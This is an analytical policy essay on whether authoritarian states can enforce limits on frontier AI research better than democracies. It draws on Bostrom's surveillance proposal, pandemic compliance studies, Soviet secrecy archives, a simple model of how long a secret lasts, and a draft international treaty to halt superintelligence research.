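A government that can keep two founders in the country by telling them at a meeting that they may not leave looks well placed to stop dangerous AI research too. The argument that it is has four premises:

1. Governments may need to control AI researchers, because controls on chips may not be enough.
2. Authoritarian states can impose such controls faster, and on more people, than democracies can.
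3. As a result, more researchers and firms in authoritarian states will obey the limits.
4. Democracies could get the same obedience only by abandoning their principles.

Alexander Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, nearly makes the claim about principles, calling it "unthinkable" that Western governments would restrict researchers as heavily as China has. But Yen is worried about losing talent to China, and an argument about stopping dangerous research needs different evidence.

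### Whether governments would need to control people

If advanced AI keeps needing large data centres, governments can control chips and leave most researchers alone. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, partly because progress can come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could make a treaty's chip limits too loose with very little warning.

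The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most extreme case for controlling people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Banning nuclear physics would not have kept this secret for long, because physicists who had lost their jobs would have guessed the reason for the ban, and some would have told their friends. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless states become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

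To survive an invention that lets individuals cause mass destruction, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom describes a tag with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. Software would screen the recordings as they arrived, and officers would look into anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. If dangerous AI ever needed only a gaming graphics card, as Byrnes expects, it is hard to see what milder system would reliably stop everyone who wanted to build such AI.

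Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. The argument also supports policing only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. Training a better language model is legal, well paid and widely admired, so the argument does little to justify policing AI research until most people condemn it as strongly as they condemn bomb-making.

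In an early reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. His doubt is weaker for AI than for most technologies, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so quickly. But a cheap model does not necessarily let one person destroy a city.

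Controls on people are therefore needed only under some conditions, and even then they need not include limits on travel. For biology, Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories. An AI company could do the same for the people who handle its strongest models without restricting their travel.

### Speed and reach

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routinely negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole country. A Roman emperor could order almost anyone's death but had trouble reaching people far from Rome. A modern democracy can tax nearly everyone's wages at source, but its leaders cannot have an opponent killed. Mann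 combines the two into four types of state.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial, such as ancient Rome | Authoritarian, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

China today is best classed as an authoritarian state. The speed and reach that the argument attributes to such states are mostly despotic power, and China clearly has more of it over individuals than democracies do. Chinese officials reportedly extended travel approval requirements to private AI firms without publishing a rule, while Taiwan needed 28 months to get a much narrower rule working. The difference is smaller for power over companies, since the American order against Anthropic took effect faster than Beijing's move to stop Ant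 Group's share sale.

Mann would not have predicted that American order. He argues that democratic states are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones, so they should find a foreign-born scientist easier to control than a leading company. The China Initiative, under which prosecutors brought criminal charges against individual academics, fits this pattern better. Anthropic's later success in one of its two lawsuits also fits, because few individuals could have paid for such a case.

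The pandemic allows a broader comparison, because nearly every government had to restrict people's movement at about the same time. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a research review, includes a study of 152 countries in which Chen and others (2021) found that a country's level of democracy did not significantly predict how fast its government responded. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, however, cites several papers for the view that autocracies did better because they could restrict freedoms faster. *Political orientation and adherence to social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites evidence that more democratic countries had more deaths per head, perhaps because their bureaucracies responded slowly. But deaths are a poor measure of speed, because they also depend on the population's age and on how honestly the government counts them.

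Authoritarian states seem able to restrict more people with less legal preparation. The claim that they always act faster has much less support.

### Whether people obey

Obedience depends more on infrastructural power. Mann suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some of it for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as democratic Britain. He makes the point in passing and gives no figures, but some are available from the pandemic.

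Chen, Frey and Presidente (2023), in *Disease and democracy*, compared daily lockdown rules with data on people's movements in more than 130 countries. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns and relied more on contact tracing, but the study found no evidence that autocracies reduced travel more effectively, and some evidence that they did worse. The working paper, *Democracy, culture, and contagion* (2020), covered 111 countries and found that movement fell about 20% more in democracies when they introduced the same policies (Oxford Martin School, *Democracies have responded more effectively to COVID-19 than autocracies, study shows*, 2020). The researchers suggest that autocracies chose harsher measures because they were worse at implementing them (Oxford Internet Institute, *Autocratic regimes less effective than democracies in responding to COVID-19*).

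If so, the harshness of a rule is poor evidence that people obey it. But a lockdown needs the cooperation of millions of people, while controlling frontier AI research would involve only a few thousand, whom the government could identify. Coercion probably works better on a group that small. The possible gain from coercion is still limited if *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is right that a ban would cut research effort by at least 90% anyway.

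Officials need honest reports to find out whether a laboratory has dropped a line of research, and powerful rulers have trouble getting them. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison 2017) draws on two decades of work in Soviet archives and uses the idea of the dictator's dilemma. The more power a ruler has, the more reason subordinates have to pretend to be loyal, so the less the ruler can trust what they say.

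The KGB, the Soviet security police, had this problem when it vetted people for secret work. In 1972 its office in the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys held 128 pieces of compromising evidence on 79 people in senior posts. Only three concerned suspicious behaviour at the time, and nearly all the rest concerned family background or things people had done at least twenty years earlier. Vetting people on such evidence would have held back many loyal people and let through disloyal ones with respectable relatives. A Chinese official deciding whether an AI researcher can safely go to Vancouver has much the same problem, because the official cannot observe what the researcher intends to say there.

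Severe secrecy rules also made ordinary work harder. In 1947 Stalin raised the penalties for accidentally revealing state secrets. The existence of each labour camp was a secret, so a camp commandant could not legally order food or use the camp's bank account. Frightened officials wrote to their superiors, who set up committees that debated the problem for years without solving it. The camps kept running by using workarounds. In Harrison's sample of KGB files from Lithuania, at least a third of the paperwork served only to track other secret paperwork, although other Soviet offices may have had less.

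The Soviet state often punished offenders mildly when it needed them. Harrison describes 88 serious cases in which managers lied about meeting their production targets. The Soviet Communist Party publicly condemned such fraud but settled many large cases with a reprimand or a transfer, because it didn't have enough competent managers to replace the offenders. Chinese officials might be similarly reluctant to punish the people who run the leading AI laboratories.

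The Soviet state also succeeded at concealment, hiding famines, mass executions and the size of its military budget for decades. *Secret Leviathan*, a later book by Harrison, describes how secrecy strengthened the Soviet state up to a point, then began to weaken its capacity to act. China today also has digital records that the KGB did not have. These can show where an engineer went and whom the engineer called, but not what an experiment was for. Chinese regulators reportedly opened their inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot only after an American company had published a report about them.

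On this evidence, authoritarian rule helps a state more with keeping secrets from outsiders than with finding out whether its own people obey.

### How long a secret lasts

Simple arithmetic shows which measures do most to prevent leaks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people know a dangerous training method and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. In general, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is each person's risk and *N* is the number of people.

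| Illustration | People who know | Yearly risk per person | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.1% | About 63% |
| Halve each person's risk | 1,000 | 0.05% | About 39% |
| Tell fewer people | 100 | 0.1% | About 10% |

Grimes (2016) used a model of this kind in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to estimate how long large conspiracies could survive. The formula appears in a later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

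Telling fewer people helps far more than halving each person's risk. To lower the chance of a leak to 10% while 1,000 people know the method, a government would have to cut individual risk tenfold. Any employer can restrict a method to the staff who need it, so the more effective measure requires no authoritarian powers. The drawback is that colleagues who don't know about a method can't improve it or notice that it is dangerous. Restricting access also mainly delays a leak, since the chance of one from 100 people rises to the same 63% over ten years.

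The formula assumes that each person's chance of leaking is independent of everyone else's, but real leaks often share a cause, such as a scandal or an unpopular crackdown. Suppose each person's risk is 1% in one year out of ten and zero in the other nine. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak in a randomly chosen year falls to about 10%, because all the leaks happen in the bad year. Assuming independence can therefore make a secret look less safe than it is in most years and much safer than it is in a crisis. The formula also omits the risk that a hacker steals the method without help from anyone on the list.

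Fear might lower the risk for most people and raise it for a few. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. The main example is Ye Wenjie, who in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is hardly evidence, but leaking a file takes far less bitterness than betraying humanity. An engineer who missed a parent's funeral abroad because an official refused the trip has a new reason to leak one.

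Keeping a discovery perfectly secret does not stop someone else from making it independently. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project but would have built its own bomb within another year or two without them. AI methods may be easier to rediscover, because several companies work on the same problems and about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight chips.

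### Who restrains the government

The premises about enforcement all depend on the government wanting the research to stop. Controls on private researchers do not restrict a government's own programme. A state that can forbid an engineer to publish or emigrate can also put the engineer to work in a military laboratory, where the same controls would help keep the project secret. An American president could likewise restrict private companies and continue the work in a classified programme.

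Bostrom notes that it is less clear how watching citizens would help when the danger comes from governments' own incentives. Stronger social control may have made past wars worse by making it easier to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. He allows that better surveillance might make treaties easier to verify, but thinks the overall effect could just as well be harmful.

A leak from a secret project can show the other parties to a treaty that a state is breaking it, so the better a state is at protecting know-how, the harder it is for others to check its promises. With the illustrative numbers above, a government that breaks an agreement can cut the yearly chance of exposure from 63% to about 10% by doing the work with 100 people instead of 1,000.

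The prospect of arms control agreements made the Soviet Union more secretive about its military spending. Its published military budget was broadly truthful until 1929. In 1930, according to Harrison, the government wanted to join disarmament talks in Geneva and decided to lie about the budget to support its diplomats. It returned to truthful figures in 1936, when hopes of disarmament had collapsed, and started concealing them again around the time that arms control talks with the United States began. The published figures eventually became so inaccurate that when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to know what the country spent on defence, nobody could tell him.

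Scher and colleagues try to deal with such secrecy in their draft treaty, which protects whistleblowers and provides for inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in any one country. But each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. A researcher's home government may also oversee interviews with foreign officials, which is meant to prevent misconduct but could easily intimidate the researcher. Scher and colleagues concede that a project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware, the kind that makes controls on people seem necessary, would be harder to find than a large one. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also acknowledged that it is difficult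 to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

Centralised command could still help a treaty work. If China's leaders decided to halt frontier research, they could summon the heads of a handful of companies and expect most of the work to stop within days. No company would get a court to suspend the order, and no election would bring in a government opposed to it. An American president might sign the same agreement and then spend a year on legislation and lawsuits. That delay matters when the two countries are close in AI capability. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

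Authoritarian leaders who can stop research with a few meetings have a real advantage in starting to comply with an agreement. But they can restart the research the same way, and a foreign government would have little chance of hearing about it. A democracy can also abandon an agreement, as any new president might, but lawmakers, journalists or unhappy employees would be more likely to make it public. Quick compliance would reassure a treaty partner only if inspectors could confirm that it lasted.

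### What democracies could do instead

Whether democracies would have to abandon their principles to enforce AI limits depends on what those principles are. Democracies already restrict some researchers, as American secrecy orders and Taiwan's travel rule show, so they gave up any principle against all such restrictions long ago. If the principle is that restrictions need a public law, reasons and a court that can overturn them, democracies can restrict quite a lot without abandoning it. Bostrom describes a case where even restrictions of that kind might not be enough. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, he argues, a country that refused universal surveillance because of a constitutional right to privacy would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists. In such a world democracies would have to abandon their principles, but nobody has shown that AI research has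 created one.

Yen proposes that democracies make researchers want to stay by offering more public funding, an open scientific culture, few obstacles to movement, and perhaps a shared visa for Australia, Britain and the United States. The chemist Charles Lieber, whom an American court sentenced for concealing ties to a Chinese recruitment programme, is now rebuilding his research career in Shenzhen with resources that Harvard did not provide. His case suggests that good laboratories attract people whatever the politics. But retaining researchers only keeps know-how from rivals; it doesn't slow dangerous research, and the extra funding would probably speed it up.

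Yen also thinks governments that pay for training can reasonably ask for something in return, such as a waiting period before a researcher joins a competitor, repayment of the costs, or reports on later jobs. Like Taiwan's travel rule, these conditions would not cover most people paid by private companies. Yen also wants employers and universities to consider "flight risk" before giving people access to the best mentors and models. Yen rejects discrimination by ethnicity or nationality, but it is unclear what other signs employers and universities would use. The KGB could not observe loyalty either, so it relied on family history. After the China Initiative, many scientists of Chinese origin would expect to be the first suspects.

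A narrower kind of research security would protect particular knowledge and leave most people alone. A government could require background checks and strict access rules for the few hundred people who handle the most dangerous methods. Ćirković suggests mapping technologies in advance to identify dangerous lines of research, so that governments can act on them before mass surveillance becomes necessary. But important steps often don't look dangerous at the time. The transformer, for example, began as a better way to translate between languages. A good map would also show attackers where to look. The physicist in Bostrom's story has a similar problem, because explaining the need for silence would spread the secret.

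The most ambitious alternative is an agreed limit on research. Scher and colleagues proposed one in a draft treaty, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) was still promoting the idea in May 2026, six months after the draft came out. The draft targets work that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, including work beyond today's methods, which could extend to brain-inspired AI. An international body would classify this work as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and similar applications would remain unrestricted. Each country would have an agency that talks to researchers working close to the restricted areas and gives them a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

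Scher and colleagues point to precedents that relied on cooperation more than force. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed not to carry out certain genetic experiments. From 1994, an international centre helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work, so that they had less reason to sell their skills. A similar scheme for AI researchers would be expensive because they are much better paid than those scientists were, but it would give them a reason to comply without the state having to hold their passports.

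In the United States, the draft's ban on publishing prohibited research would face the presumption against prior restraint, which the hydrogen-bomb case tested. The claim that democracies would have to give something up is most convincing here. A narrower law aimed at particular papers might survive in court but would allow more of the research to be published.

Critics also ask who would decide what counts as a threat. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the growing tendency to treat risks to humanity as security emergencies, and cite Bostrom's surveillance proposal as the most dramatic example. They fear that powerful states could pursue their own interests in humanity's name. A council that starts with two members and can change the list of forbidden research comes close to what they fear, even if other countries join later.

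Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed it, leaving one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They propose to limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. Their argument is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon. Readers who think it is unlikely or far away would be accepting decades of research controls to avoid a danger they don't believe in.

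The draft also has little political support so far. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they suggested starting with smaller steps that build confidence and transparency. One such step would be letting American and Chinese researchers meet without having to report on the conversation afterwards. China has reportedly done the opposite since early 2025, when officials began asking travellers to report on their foreign contacts.
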